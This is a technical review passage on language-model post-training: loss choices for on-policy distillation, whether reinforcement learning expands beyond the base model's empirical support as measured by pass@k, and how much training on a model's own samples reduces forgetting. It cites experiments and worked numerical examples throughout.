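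With the teacher's top 2 in the example, $\pi(S)$ is 70.1%, so $-\log \pi(S)$ is 0.36 and the KL within the set is 3.43. The $-\log \pi(S)$ term does little for a rare token like D, because its gradient raises each token in the set in proportion to the probability the student already gives it. In one step, it raises A's logit by 0.30 and D's by only 0.0004. Almost all of D's rise of 0.624 comes from the KL within the set. The main use of $-\log \pi(S)$ is to lower the probability of tokens that the teacher doesn't favour. If the student already gives the set 98% of its probability, the term is only 0.02.

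Reverse KL can't include this term automatically, because the target is zero outside $S$ and any student probability there would make the reverse KL infinite. The program has to renormalise the student over $S$ and add the term separately if it is needed. Fang and colleagues tried reverse KL with and without the term.

The full method, D²-OPD, also changes the target by extrapolating beyond the teacher, in a direction that combines how post-training changed the teacher with how the teacher differs from the initial student. A cap on the KL between target and teacher limits how far the target moves. With the main experiment's cap, tokens with a total probability of 0.1% under the teacher can have at most about 25% under the target.

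The table shows average accuracy on the three competition sets for Qwen3-4B-Base with Qwen3-8B as the teacher. D²-OPD and its variants use the teacher's top 16 tokens as their token sets.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary on-policy distillation | 27.6% |
| D²-OPD without extrapolation (forward KL towards the teacher) | 34.2% |
| D²-OPD without the limit on KL from the teacher | 43.3% |
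| D²-OPD with reverse KL | 44.4% |
| D²-OPD with reverse KL plus $-\log \pi(S)$ | 45.4% |
| D²-OPD, full method | 47.2% |

Extrapolation accounts for 13 points, far more than the choice of divergence. Adding $-\log \pi(S)$ to reverse KL raised the average by 1 point, but the entire gain came from AIME25, and accuracy on the other two sets fell slightly. Each figure comes from a single training run. When Fang and colleagues varied the two settings that control extrapolation, the full method's average ranged from 45.0% to 47.8%, so a difference of one or two points is weak evidence. They didn't test forward KL without $-\log \pi(S)$, which would show the term's value more directly.

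The evidence for forward KL on the teacher's set is somewhat stronger in the pair that had benefited from a warm-up. Without extrapolation or fine-tuning, forward KL reached 18.9%, compared with 14.2% for ordinary on-policy distillation and 20.8% for the warm-up followed by distillation, so it achieved about 70% of the warm-up's improvement. The ordinary method follows Li, Zuo and colleagues' implementation, which by default uses reverse KL on the student's top 16 tokens, so this comparison changes both the divergence and the set.

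### Does a longer sum give a better model?

The most direct comparison of a full-vocabulary loss with a sampled-token loss is by Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*. Their teacher is the initial model with a reference solution in its prompt. They trained Qwen3-4B with each loss and measured how often at least one of eight attempts at a competition problem succeeded.

| Loss | AIME25, Pass@8 | HMMT25, Pass@8 |
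|---|---|---|
| Full vocabulary | 84.1% | 60.0% |
| Sampled token | 82.1% | 57.3% |

AIME25 has only 30 problems, so a 2-point lead there amounts to less than one problem. The two losses also appear to differ in their divergence as well as in the number of tokens they use. The sampled-token loss uses reverse KL, whereas Zhao, Xie and colleagues say they adopted forward KL for their other experiments after comparing divergences. In that comparison, with Qwen3-1.7B, forward KL raised AIME25 accuracy from 36.7% to 43.9% after 50 steps, while reverse KL reached only 37.5%. The divergence alone could explain the full-vocabulary lead.

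Under reverse KL, summing the loss over more tokens makes little difference. Li, Zuo and colleagues compared the sampled-token loss with losses over the student's top 1, 4, 16 and 64 tokens, and only the top-1 loss did clearly worse. It always uses the student's most probable token, so a small change in the student can abruptly change which token the loss includes. The sampled-token loss also uses one token at a time, but draws it from the student's distribution. Going beyond four tokens barely improved accuracy, although training was smoother with 16 or 64.

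*Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* likewise found closely matched results for the top 16 tokens and the full vocabulary with a Qwen3-1.7B student. Over 200 updates, the paper's runs with larger teachers reduced the loss by only 25% on average, compared with 96% when the teacher was a copy of the student that had received further reinforcement learning. Using the full vocabulary didn't solve this problem in the case tested.

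These results fit the gradients derived earlier, since the sampled-token and full-vocabulary losses have the same average gradient and tokens outside the student's top 16 contribute little to it.

Training on the teacher's top k tokens has produced larger gains over the sampled-token loss, though not all of the gains come from the extra tokens. Fu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with OpenThinker3-7B as the teacher and tested it on five mathematics benchmarks. Average accuracy was 36.4% with the sampled-token loss and 41.7% with reverse KL on the teacher's top k, with both models' probabilities renormalised over those k tokens.

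The student and teacher sometimes split the same text into different tokens. For example, the student might split the marker that opens its reasoning at different points than the teacher would, and the sampled-token loss then penalises the student for a correct marker. When Fu and colleagues excluded the problematic markers, training with the sampled-token loss reached 40.7%, so this simple fix produced most of the improvement.

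The loss over the teacher's top k tokens beat the sampled-token loss only when the student generated its text with top-p sampling, which keeps unlikely tokens out of the prefixes. On AIME24, averaged over 32 attempts per problem, the top-k loss scored 23.6% with top-p sampling, compared with 21.6% for the sampled-token loss. With unrestricted sampling, the top-k loss scored 17.7% and the sampled-token loss 20.4%.

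Fu and colleagues also tried adding the student's sampled token to the teacher's set. When the student trained only on mathematics, this raised average accuracy from 41.7% to 42.9%. When training alternated between mathematics and simulated household tasks, adding the token lowered mathematics accuracy from 41.7% to 26.9%, slightly below the untrained student's 28.2%. They treat these results as preliminary and don't claim a general ranking of the sets.

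Large developers differ in which loss they use. DeepSeek says in its V4 report that it uses the full vocabulary for steadier gradients. Two papers, one by Fu and colleagues and one by Li, Zuo and colleagues, cite Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash technical report (2026) as an example of the sampled-token loss. Both also list GLM-5 (2026) among the models whose developers use on-policy distillation, but don't specify how many vocabulary tokens its loss covers at each position.

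### Are the tokens outside the shared set worth learning?

Rare tokens seem to matter little in experiments by Li, Zuo and colleagues. Throughout a successful run, the tokens that appeared in both the student's and the teacher's top 16 held 97–99% of each model's probability on average. Training on these shared tokens alone worked almost as well as training on the student's full top 16, while training only on tokens that appeared in just one of the two sets did consistently worse.

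This shows that reverse KL makes little use of tokens outside the shared set. Its gradient already implies this, because the student gives those tokens at most a few percent of its probability in total. Finding out whether the student could learn something useful from them would require repeating the experiment with forward KL.

The choice of teacher also limits the result. The teacher, JustRL-1.5B, is the student after further reinforcement learning, so the two models had probably learned most of the same words and methods. By contrast, in the earlier experiment on new programming interfaces, the student lacked the exact names it needed.

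An average of 97–99% can also hide the positions where correcting the student matters most. In the failed solutions that Li, Hou and colleagues examined, 9% of forks were blind, meaning that the teacher's most probable token was missing from the student's top 16. Forks made up 14% of all positions in a larger set of student solutions. If 9% of those forks were also blind, the token would be missing at about one position in 80, or roughly 17 times in a solution of typical length.

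Supplying the teacher's token at a blind fork raised the success rate by 5.3 points, compared with 1.4 points for forks in general. Most of this difference arose because the student did worse than usual when it continued from a blind fork without that token, not because the token led to much better results. Blind forks therefore help locate where the student is likely to fail, but the missing token is rarely the only cause.

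### Which positions drive the update?

Updates are as uneven across positions as across tokens. Under the sampled-token loss, the size of an update to the logits is the magnitude of the advantage times the length of the gradient of the drawn token's log-probability. If the student gives that token a probability of $\pi$, this length is between $1-\pi$ and $1.41(1-\pi)$, so for a token with a probability of 99% it is at most 0.014. Drawing a token to which the student gives nearly all the probability therefore hardly changes the logits, unless the teacher gives that token a much lower probability.

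Li, Hou and colleagues scored 5.24 million positions with both the student and the teacher before training. The two models gave the highest probability to the same token at 86% of positions, and the top fifth of positions by reverse KL contributed 94% of the loss.

Zhao, Xie and colleagues found that stylistic tokens, such as the words that connect steps of reasoning, often had a much higher divergence than numbers and mathematical operators. They therefore capped how much any single vocabulary entry could add to the loss at a position. Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy declined without this cap but not with it.

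Even so, large disagreements are a useful guide to where the teacher can help. In Li, Hou and colleagues' replacement experiment, choosing forks by reverse KL gave accuracy 18 points higher than choosing them at random, with about 25 replacements per solution in both cases. But a classifier that used all the features they measured was barely better than chance at predicting which individual replacements would help, scoring 0.55 where chance is 0.5 and perfect prediction is 1.

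A position's share of the loss can also differ from its share of the gradient. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* reports that, in runs with larger teachers, the squared norm of the whole gradient, relative to the loss, fell about tenfold while more than 60% of the loss remained. Li, Zuo and colleagues saw a similar mismatch late in training, when a failed run had stronger disagreement between teacher and student on the shared tokens than a successful run, but a smaller gradient. They suspect that the updates from different positions partly cancelled out, but they didn't measure this. As shown earlier, reverse KL can also produce a tiny gradient at a single prefix if the student is almost certain of the wrong token. Choosing training positions by their loss could therefore select some that hardly change the student.

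## Does reinforcement learning stay within what the model could already produce?

Reinforcement learning mostly stays within what the model could already produce, if that means what it produced at least once in several thousand attempts. With the same number of attempts, models trained with a verifier solve few problems that the base model doesn't, and they usually fail on a larger number that it does solve. But no theorem guarantees this, and on a few kinds of puzzle the trained model clearly outperforms the base model at every number of attempts tested.

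### Two kinds of support

A softmax never returns exactly zero, so the exact support of any language model includes every possible response, before and after training. A theorem that training cannot enlarge the exact support is therefore true, but it does not limit which answers a model can learn.

Only the sampling program can give a token a probability of exactly zero. *SAGE* (Lee, Kang and Hwang, 2026) uses min-p sampling during training, which discards any token with less than 1% of the top token's probability. In the four-token example, where A has 70%, the cutoff is 0.7%. D, at 0.1%, would never appear in a rollout.

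Empirical support is a useful way to define what a model can already produce. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) originally defined it as the set of correct responses with a probability above a small threshold ε, such as one in 10,000. Nobody can list all of these for a real problem, so the paper's October 2026 revision counts questions instead. A question is within a model's reach if at least one of the model's sampled responses passes the verifier. Failing every time doesn't prove that a question is out of reach, because even after 8,192 failures the success rate could be as high as one in 2,700, at 95% confidence.

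### What the support-preservation theorem assumes

Lee and colleagues state the theorem for empirical support:

$$\mathrm{supp}_\epsilon(\pi_{\text{RL}}) \subseteq \mathrm{supp}_\epsilon(\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually the model before training. If the theorem holds, every correct response with probability above ε under the trained model already had probability above ε under the reference model.

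The theorem assumes that training uses a method such as GRPO with a reverse-KL penalty for moving away from the reference model. It also assumes that ε is too small to detect from the rollouts, and that sampling and updates follow "standard" procedures, which Lee and colleagues don't define. They credit the result to Wu and colleagues and give no proof.

The KL penalty can't be what enforces it. With a penalty of strength β, Lee and colleagues show that the best possible model is

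$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $r(y)$ is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. They set β to 0.05, so a correct response gains a factor of $e^{20}$, about 485 million, over a wrong one. If the only correct response starts at one in a million, its probability under the best model is 99.8%. What stands in the way is that the rollouts may never contain it.

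The 2025 version of *The Invisible Leash* bounds the probability that a rare response can have after one update, but the bound is too loose to support the theorem. It contains the term $\sqrt{2\delta}$, where δ is the limit on the KL divergence between the current model and the base model. Even with δ at 0.01, the bound allows a rare response to reach a probability of 14%. Keeping that probability below one in 10,000 would require a δ of at most five billionths.

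Over many updates, the theorem can also fail without any unusual luck, because each update changes what the model samples next. Suppose the model picks a certain opening 1% of the time. After that opening, it nearly always finishes with a standard proof, but once in 1,000 times it writes an unusual one. Both proofs are correct, and every other response fails. The unusual proof starts with a probability of one in 100,000, below the empirical support threshold of one in 10,000. Rewarding the standard proof makes the opening more likely. Once the opening reaches 50%, the unusual proof has a probability of one in 2,000 and is in the empirical support, even if the model has never written it.

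A rare response can also turn up by chance if training returns to the same problem often enough, and rewarding it makes it more likely to be sampled again. The theorem describes a single update with few rollouts fairly well, but not a whole training run.

Wu and colleagues have since revised their own theory. In the 2025 version, they claimed that any update lowers the entropy of the model's responses, and they presented reinforcement learning as a conservative reweighting of what the base model already does. In an appendix to the revision, they give a counterexample to the entropy claim, in which raising the probability of a correct answer from 10% to 50% raises entropy from 0.325 to 0.693. They also prove that ideal reweighting multiplies the probability of every correct response to a question by the same factor, which is never less than one. Pass@k then can't fall for any k, and some questions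 may become solvable within a practical number of samples.

So the ideal solution can't explain the losses that Wu and colleagues measured. These losses must come from how training is done in practice, with few samples, shared weights and often no KL penalty. Without the penalty, a model that always writes the same correct answer gets the same reward as one that writes ten different correct answers, so the objective doesn't discourage losing the other nine.

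### What trained models gained and lost

Wu and colleagues compared released models with the models they were trained from. For models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, they sampled 8,192 responses to each mathematics question and 2,048 to each question on other subjects, including science, code and factual knowledge. They halved both numbers for 14-billion-parameter models.

In the table, a question is "lost" if only the base model solved it and "gained" if only the trained model did. Retention is the share of the base model's solved questions that the trained model also solved. The last column is the share of the trained model's solved questions that the base model did not solve.

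| Trained model | Lost | Gained | Retention | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v1 | 163 | 36 | 94% | 1.5% |
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 175 | 48 | 93% | 2.0% |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 56 | 28 | 98% | 1.0% |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 86 | 26 | 97% | 1.0% |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 23 | 8 | 99% | 0.3% |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 23 | 16 | 99% | 0.6% |

ProRL is a long reinforcement learning run by NVIDIA researchers, with thousands of training steps in its second version. It gained the most questions in the table and also lost the most. The first version's losses were heaviest on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, where it lost 26 of the 101 questions the base model had solved and gained three.

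Some of this is sampling noise. If both models solve a question about once in 8,000 attempts, either one may miss it. But if the two models were equally good, such noise should produce about as many gains as losses, and 163 against 36 is far from even. For Phi4-Reason-Plus, 23 against 16 could easily be chance. So could the result of a comparison outside the table, in which a version of OLMo-2-1B trained with a verifier lost 104 questions and gained 83 at 256 attempts. About 10% of the questions that trained model solved were new, so 2% isn't a general limit.

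The number of problems a model loses can also grow during training. Wu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and tested it every 30 steps on a set of olympiad problems. At step 30 it had gained 13 problems and lost 22. By step 300 it had gained 5 and lost 61, and the share it solved within 256 attempts had fallen from 88.0% to 79.7%. On two other benchmarks, some intermediate checkpoints had gained more problems than they lost, but training ended with a net loss on both.

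The pattern is clearest on leg_counting, a puzzle from the Reasoning Gym collection. With one attempt, ProRL solved 28% and the base model 4%. ProRL reached 30% with two attempts and did not improve after that. With 128 attempts, both solved 30%, and with 1,024 the base model reached 40%.

For any single question, pass@k rises only if the success rate rises. The average pass@k curves from before and after training can therefore cross only if training raises the success rate on some questions and lowers it on others. Suppose a model solves one question 50% of the time and another 1% of the time, and training changes these rates to 95% and 0%. Average pass@1 rises from 25.5% to 47.5%, but average pass@256 falls from 96% to 50%.

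Supervised fine-tuning behaved differently in a direct comparison. Starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Wu and colleagues compared a fine-tuned model with one trained by DAPO. On Minerva, a set of 272 quantitative science questions, the results were:

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 63.2% | – | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 36.0% | 66.9% | 18 | 28 |
| DAPO | 40.8% | 55.2% | 34 | 12 |

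DAPO was better than fine-tuning with one attempt, the two were about level at 16, and fine-tuning was ahead by almost 12 points at 256. Fine-tuning also gained more questions than it lost on the MATH and olympiad sets, where DAPO lost more than it gained. These results would be expected if a model needs text from outside its own samples to reach new solutions. However, as explained earlier, this kind of comparison changes several things at once, and on AIME 2024 DAPO was ahead by one problem at 256 attempts.

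### Where training extended the model's reach

On three other Reasoning Gym tasks, ProRL kept its lead at the largest budget that Wu and colleagues tried.

| Task | Base, 1 attempt | ProRL, 1 attempt | Largest budget | Base | ProRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| graph_color_vertex20 | 0% | 88.1% | 4,096 | 90.1% | 100% |
| arc_1d | 1.0% | 4.0% | 2,048 | 57.0% | 68.0% |
| boxnet | 2.4% | 9.7% | 16,384 | 34.5% | 49.2% |

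The boxnet result is the hardest to reconcile with a fixed boundary, because near the end the base model gains only about two points each time the number of attempts doubles. At that rate, it would need roughly 200 times as many attempts to reach ProRL's 49.2%.

Wu and colleagues suggest two explanations. The first is that graph colouring requires many small choices that all have to be right, so a model that usually gets each one right may still almost never solve the whole puzzle. If it makes 20 independent choices and gets each right 70% of the time, it succeeds about once in 1,250 attempts. Raising the accuracy of each choice to 99% raises the success rate to 82%. Training would then only need to make steps the model can already take more reliable. The second explanation is formatting. ProRL had trained on Reasoning Gym and had learned the expected answer format, whereas the base model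 often wrote its answers in other forms. Wu and colleagues adjusted the prompts and the answer checking to allow for this, but they don't rule out that formatting explains part of the gain.

Even where the base model catches up, whether training appears to have added anything depends on how many attempts are allowed. On a task about dice, ProRL solved every question within 32 attempts. The base model solved only 10% of the questions in 32 attempts, but solved all of them within 8,192.

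The logic-puzzle experiment by Peng and colleagues, mentioned earlier, gives similarly mixed evidence. GRPO training on SynLogic puzzles raised the share of held-out SynLogic puzzles that Qwen2.5-7B could solve within 128 attempts from 28.7% to 48.6%. On BBH, a broader set of reasoning tasks, the same training lowered that share from 94.2% to 86.8%. The model could therefore solve more puzzles of the kind it trained on, but fewer of the broader tasks, nearly all of which it could solve before training.

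### More rollouts per prompt

If the limit comes from what the rollouts contain, generating more of them should help. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BroRL*, argue that training often stalls because it uses too few rollouts, not because reinforcement learning has reached its limit. (Four of the five people who wrote *The Invisible Leash* also worked on BroRL, so the two papers don't come from opposing camps.)

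Their argument tracks the total probability of correct tokens at one prefix through one update. Let $C$ be this total and $W = 1 - C$ the total for wrong tokens. Correct tokens earn $R_c \geq 0$ and wrong ones $R_w \leq 0$. For $N$ rollouts and step size η, the change is

$$\Delta C = \frac{\eta}{N}\Big[(R_c - S)\,W a + (S - R_w)\,C b + S\,(C u_- - W u_+)\Big]$$

$a$ and $b$ are the sums of squared probabilities over the sampled correct and sampled wrong tokens. $u_+$ and $u_-$ are the same sums over the unsampled correct and unsampled wrong tokens. $S$ is the sum of reward times probability over the sampled tokens.

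The terms with $a$ and $b$ are never negative, because raising a sampled correct token takes probability from wrong ones and lowering a sampled wrong token frees probability for correct ones. The last term, from tokens that appear in no rollout, can have either sign. Suppose A and B are both correct in the four-token example, and the model draws B once and earns +1. An ordinary policy-gradient step of size 1 raises B's logit by 0.75 and lowers A's by 0.70. B gains most of the probability A loses, but C gains a little too, so the total probability of the correct tokens falls from 95.0% to 94.8%.

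With more rollouts, A would almost certainly be among the samples. On average, an unsampled token of probability $p$ contributes $p^2(1-p)^N$ to these sums, which shrinks towards zero as $N$ grows. Liu and colleagues simulated training with 128,000 tokens, of which 10,000 were correct, and up to 51,200 rollouts per step. Some correct tokens lost probability when there were few rollouts, but none did when there were very many.

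In the ordinary policy gradient, a baseline can remove the same problem with less computation. Each draw changes the logit of an unsampled token $v$ by $-A\,\pi(v)$. If all the rollouts pass through the same prefix and their advantages sum to zero, these changes cancel for any number of rollouts. Subtracting the group average in GRPO meets this condition at the start of a response, provided every response has equal weight. Later, the rollouts have diverged, and the advantages of those that reach a given prefix need not sum to zero. The mass-balance argument therefore matters most in the middle and at the end of long responses.

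Liu and colleagues continued training a ProRL model after its first 3,000 steps, using either 16 or 512 rollouts per prompt on the same hardware.

| Training | Extra hours | Mathematics | Code | Reasoning Gym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 61.7 | 52.0 | 61.3 |
| 16 rollouts | 134 | 62.0 | 52.7 | 61.5 |
| 512 rollouts | 123 | 62.9 | 53.5 | 62.8 |
| 512 rollouts | 174 | 63.0 | 54.2 | 63.1 |

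The model with 512 rollouts kept improving where the other had stalled, but its average advantage at a single attempt was only a third of a percentage point on more than 10,000 test problems. It also trained with a higher learning rate and fewer prompts per step, and generated its samples almost twice as fast, so the number of rollouts isn't the only difference between the two.

These scores don't show whether the model could solve problems it never solved before, because they don't measure coverage at large budgets. Going from 16 to 512 rollouts raises the chance of sampling a one-in-1,000 token from 1.6% to 40%. For a one-in-a-million token, the chance with 512 rollouts is only 0.05%. Some benchmarks didn't improve in either setting, and Liu and colleagues suggest that even 512 rollouts may be too few for the hardest problems.

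### How the top token crowds out the rest

At each position, most of the change takes place among a handful of candidate tokens. Peng and colleagues found that only a few tokens at each position have appreciable probability. During GRPO training, the most likely token gained probability relative to the others, and the model sampled it more and more often. Training only on correct answers strengthened this shift, and training only on wrong answers slowed it.

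This shows that the distribution narrows, but not which token becomes most likely. Peng and colleagues rerank the tokens at each point in training, so the most likely token at the end may have been second or third at the start.

As shown earlier, the expected policy gradient doesn't favour a token merely because the model samples it often, so luck has to play a part. In their toy problem, the model writes three letters from A to D, and six of the 64 possible sequences earn a reward. After GRPO training, the model wrote only one of the six, BDC. The rewards don't favour BDC over BDA, which is also correct. But if BDC comes up more often in a few batches by chance, it gets more of the reinforcement, and the alternatives can disappear unless something counteracts this.

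Adding an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading its probability, recovered all six sequences but cut accuracy to 48%, because it also spread probability to letters that can't lead to a correct answer. Peng and colleagues' method, Candidate-aware Support Preservation (CaSP), spreads probability only among the most likely tokens. In a correct answer, the sampled token normally has a target of 1 and every other token a target of 0. CaSP takes a small share α of the target and divides it among the top $N$ tokens. With α at 0.05 and $N$ at 2, B's logit rises whenever its probability falls below 2.5%, even though the model drew A. In wrong answers, CaSP increases the penalty if the sampled token was the model's most likely token, since a penalty helps the alternatives only in that case. CaSP makes both changes only at positions where the model is uncertain.

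In the toy problem, CaSP kept all six sequences with perfect accuracy. The table gives averages over six mathematics benchmarks, with 256 attempts for the smaller model and 128 for the larger.

| Training | 7B, one attempt | 7B, many attempts | 32B, one attempt | 32B, many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8% | 76.4% | 29.4% | 75.9% |
| GRPO | 41.7% | 76.1% | 46.5% | 71.6% |
| CaSP | 43.4% | 80.5% | 49.0% | 76.5% |

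On the 32-billion-parameter model, GRPO lost more than four points of coverage. CaSP lost none and was also more accurate with a single attempt. Improving accuracy therefore doesn't require losing coverage. But CaSP protects tokens already near the top. As Peng and colleagues acknowledge, it can't recover a token outside the top $N$, so D would still have to be sampled by chance.

Lee and colleagues try to reach less likely responses by changing the reference model in the KL penalty. In the most successful version of SAGE, a response earns a bonus for passing through positions where the model is uncertain. In their example, the first step of a rare correct solution has an entropy of 5.0, and the first step of a common one has 0.1. But both steps follow the same prompt, so their formula gives both the same entropy and the bonus cancels. The bonus can favour paths that lead to uncertain positions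 later, but it can't favour a rare token over a common one at the same position.

### What the pass@k debate now rests on

The debate began in 2025 with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* It reported that models trained with reinforcement learning solve more problems than their base models when given few attempts, but fewer when given many, and read this as a sign that reinforcement learning doesn't add new reasoning ability. ProRL replied that this holds mainly in areas such as mathematics, where base models were already trained heavily, and that longer reinforcement learning does expand what a model can solve on tasks where the base model struggles. The results above support the observations on both sides, and the disagreement is now mostly about how to interpret a success in thousands of attempts.

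One problem is that a model can guess the right answer, since answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999. With 8,192 random guesses, the chance of hitting the right number is 99.97%, higher than the 80% that the 1.5-billion-parameter base model scored on AIME 2025. At that budget, a model with more varied answers has an advantage even if its reasoning is worse. Reinforcement learning does make answers less varied: across 32 responses per question, the entropy of ProRL's final answers was about half that of its base model. Wu and colleagues note that verifiers may check only the final answer, and they discuss a stricter measure from Wen and colleagues (2025) that also requires correct reasoning. By that measure, the case for reinforcement learning looks stronger.

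The sampling settings can distort the comparison in the same direction. Wu and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6, which sharpens the model's distribution before sampling, and top-p sampling with a threshold of 95%. If a model has two possible continuations and gives the less likely one a probability of 20%, these settings reduce that to 9%. If training lowers the probability from 20% to 10%, the settings reduce it to zero, so a moderate change in the model looks like a complete loss, however many samples are drawn. This probably matters less for ProRL, whose token-level entropy rose during training, than for the AceReason and Skywork models, whose entropy fell.

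Both problems get worse as the number of attempts grows. With unrestricted sampling and enough attempts, any softmax model solves every problem, so results at very large numbers of attempts can't show the limits of a model's ability. A comparison at a few dozen or a few hundred attempts, with the reasoning checked and the sampler unrestricted, would better show what training adds. The strongest evidence of real losses comes from tests where guessing is harder, such as SimpleQA, and from the DAPO run, where losses on olympiad problems grew steadily at only 256 attempts.

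### Matching a target without a teacher

If the problem is that the reward is the same whichever correct answers the model keeps, one remedy is to specify the whole distribution the model should have. A natural target, which doesn't require a teacher model, is the base model's distribution with the wrong answers removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled to sum to one. If the base model writes one correct solution 9.9% of the time and the only other one 0.1% of the time, the target gives them 99% and 1%.

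Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty already does something close to this. Writing $\pi^*$ for the best model in the formula above and $Z$ for the constant that makes its probabilities sum to one, the objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

Since $Z$ doesn't depend on the model being trained, maximising this objective is the same as minimising the reverse KL to $\pi^*$. As β shrinks, $\pi^*$ approaches the base model's distribution restricted to correct answers.

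Training with forward KL to the same target is just as easy to set up. The program samples from the base model, discards the wrong answers and fine-tunes on the rest. As shown earlier, training on samples from a distribution follows, on average, the forward-KL gradient towards that distribution.

When a model can't match the target exactly, forward KL favors covering all the correct answers over avoiding wrong ones, and reverse KL does the opposite. Suppose the correct answers to a problem are AC and BD, equally likely in the target, and a very limited model picks its second letter independently of its first. Under forward KL, it learns to pick each letter half the time, so it produces both correct answers, but half of its outputs are wrong. Under reverse KL, it has to avoid the wrong answers AD and BC completely, so it produces only AC or only BD. Its outputs are then always correct, but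 it never produces the other solution.

Lee and colleagues tested a related choice by replacing GRPO's reverse-KL penalty with a forward-KL one. Their reference is the whole base model, including its wrong answers, so forward KL keeps some probability on those too. By their formula for the best model, a β of 0.05 leaves each wrong answer with about 5% of its original probability. With reverse KL and the same β, if half of the base model's answers are correct, the probability of each wrong answer falls by a factor of more than 200 million. The table shows averages over three sets of mathematics problems.

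| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 22.7% | 70.8% |
| GRPO with reverse KL | 26.6% | 71.4% |
| GRPO without a KL penalty | 25.8% | 70.1% |
| GRPO with forward KL | 26.5% | 72.7% |
| GRPO with SAGE's uncertainty bonus | 28.4% | 72.9% |

As expected, coverage was highest with forward KL, lower with reverse KL, and lowest with no penalty. But these differences were small compared with the variation between seeds, which was often two or three points on single benchmarks. Forward KL barely reduced accuracy here, perhaps because real training never gets close to the best model in the formula.

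Filtering the base model's answers also limits training to the answers that are sampled. The filtered target includes a correct answer with a probability of one in a million, but a program that draws 10,000 samples will almost certainly miss it and so can't train on it. Matching a filtered target can keep a model from losing solutions it already had, but teaching it solutions outside its empirical support requires another source of text or probabilities.

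## Does training on a model's own samples reduce forgetting and side effects?

Models that train on their own samples often forget less, but the samples may not be the main reason. When researchers kept the teacher fixed and changed only the source of the training text, forgetting depended mostly on the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights.

Forgetting here means getting worse at tasks other than the one being trained. A model's logits for all prefixes depend on the same weights, so the "own samples" argument does not establish that reinforcement learning should cause little forgetting. That conclusion would follow if the model kept a separate list of logits for every prefix.

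### How an update reaches text the model never wrote

In the decomposition by Strauss and colleagues, the gradient on the weights is the direct gradient multiplied by the Jacobian, $J$. Suppose training visits only the prefix $c_1$, where the direct gradient is $g(c_1)$. A step of size $\eta$ changes the weights by $-\eta J(c_1)^\top g(c_1)$. For a small step, the logits at any other prefix $c_2$ then change by about

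$$\Delta z(c_2) \approx -\eta\, J(c_2)\, J(c_1)^\top g(c_1)$$

This can be large even if the model never visited $c_2$. It is zero only if the weights that training changed have no effect at $c_2$, or if their effects cancel out.

A toy model has a single weight, $w$, which starts at 0. On prompt 1, token A has a logit of $w$ and token B has a logit of 0. On prompt 2, token C has a logit of $3 - 2w$ and token D has a logit of 0. The right answers are A and C, and the model initially gives them probabilities of 50% and 95%.

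Training uses only prompt 1. The model draws A and earns an advantage of +1, so with a step size of 1, $w$ rises to 0.5 and A's probability rises to 62%. C's logit drops from 3 to 2, and its probability drops to 88%. By the time A reaches 90%, C is down to 20%, although the model hasn't written a single token in response to prompt 2. (If C's logit were $3 + 2w$, the same training would have made C more likely.)

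Fine-tuning on the outputs of a teacher that always writes A would do the same damage, because a model with one weight has only one way to give A a probability of 90%. A real model has billions of weights and many ways to solve a new task, and some do less damage than others. Training on the model's own samples could still help if it tends to find the less damaging solutions.

### Reinforcement learning compared with fine-tuning

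Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For each task, they trained dozens of models with GRPO and with supervised fine-tuning under different settings, then compared the best trade-offs between new and old skills. For the language models, they measured old skills on six benchmarks, including general knowledge, common sense and programming. These skills barely changed under GRPO, even without a KL penalty, but got worse under supervised fine-tuning. The decline was sharpest when training on mathematics, where even a small gain on the new task came with a large loss in old skills.

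Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in *Retaining by Doing*, which compares GRPO with fine-tuning on correct answers written by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The table shows the gain on the training task and the average drop on other tasks, in percentage points. A negative drop is a small improvement. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions, MMLU tests general knowledge, and Countdown asks for an equation that reaches a target number.

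| Model | Training task | Fine-tuning: gain | Fine-tuning: drop | GRPO: gain | GRPO: drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

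Some of these losses may reflect changes in how the model responds rather than lost knowledge. On AlpacaEval, a test of chat responses, the Llama model's win rate fell from 41.6% to exactly 0% after fine-tuning on Countdown, which could happen if the model had started to treat every prompt as a number puzzle. But fine-tuning probably changes more than the format of responses. Shenfeld and colleagues compared their models' internal representations of Wikipedia paragraphs before and after training, using a similarity score where 1 means no change. The score was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after fine-tuning.

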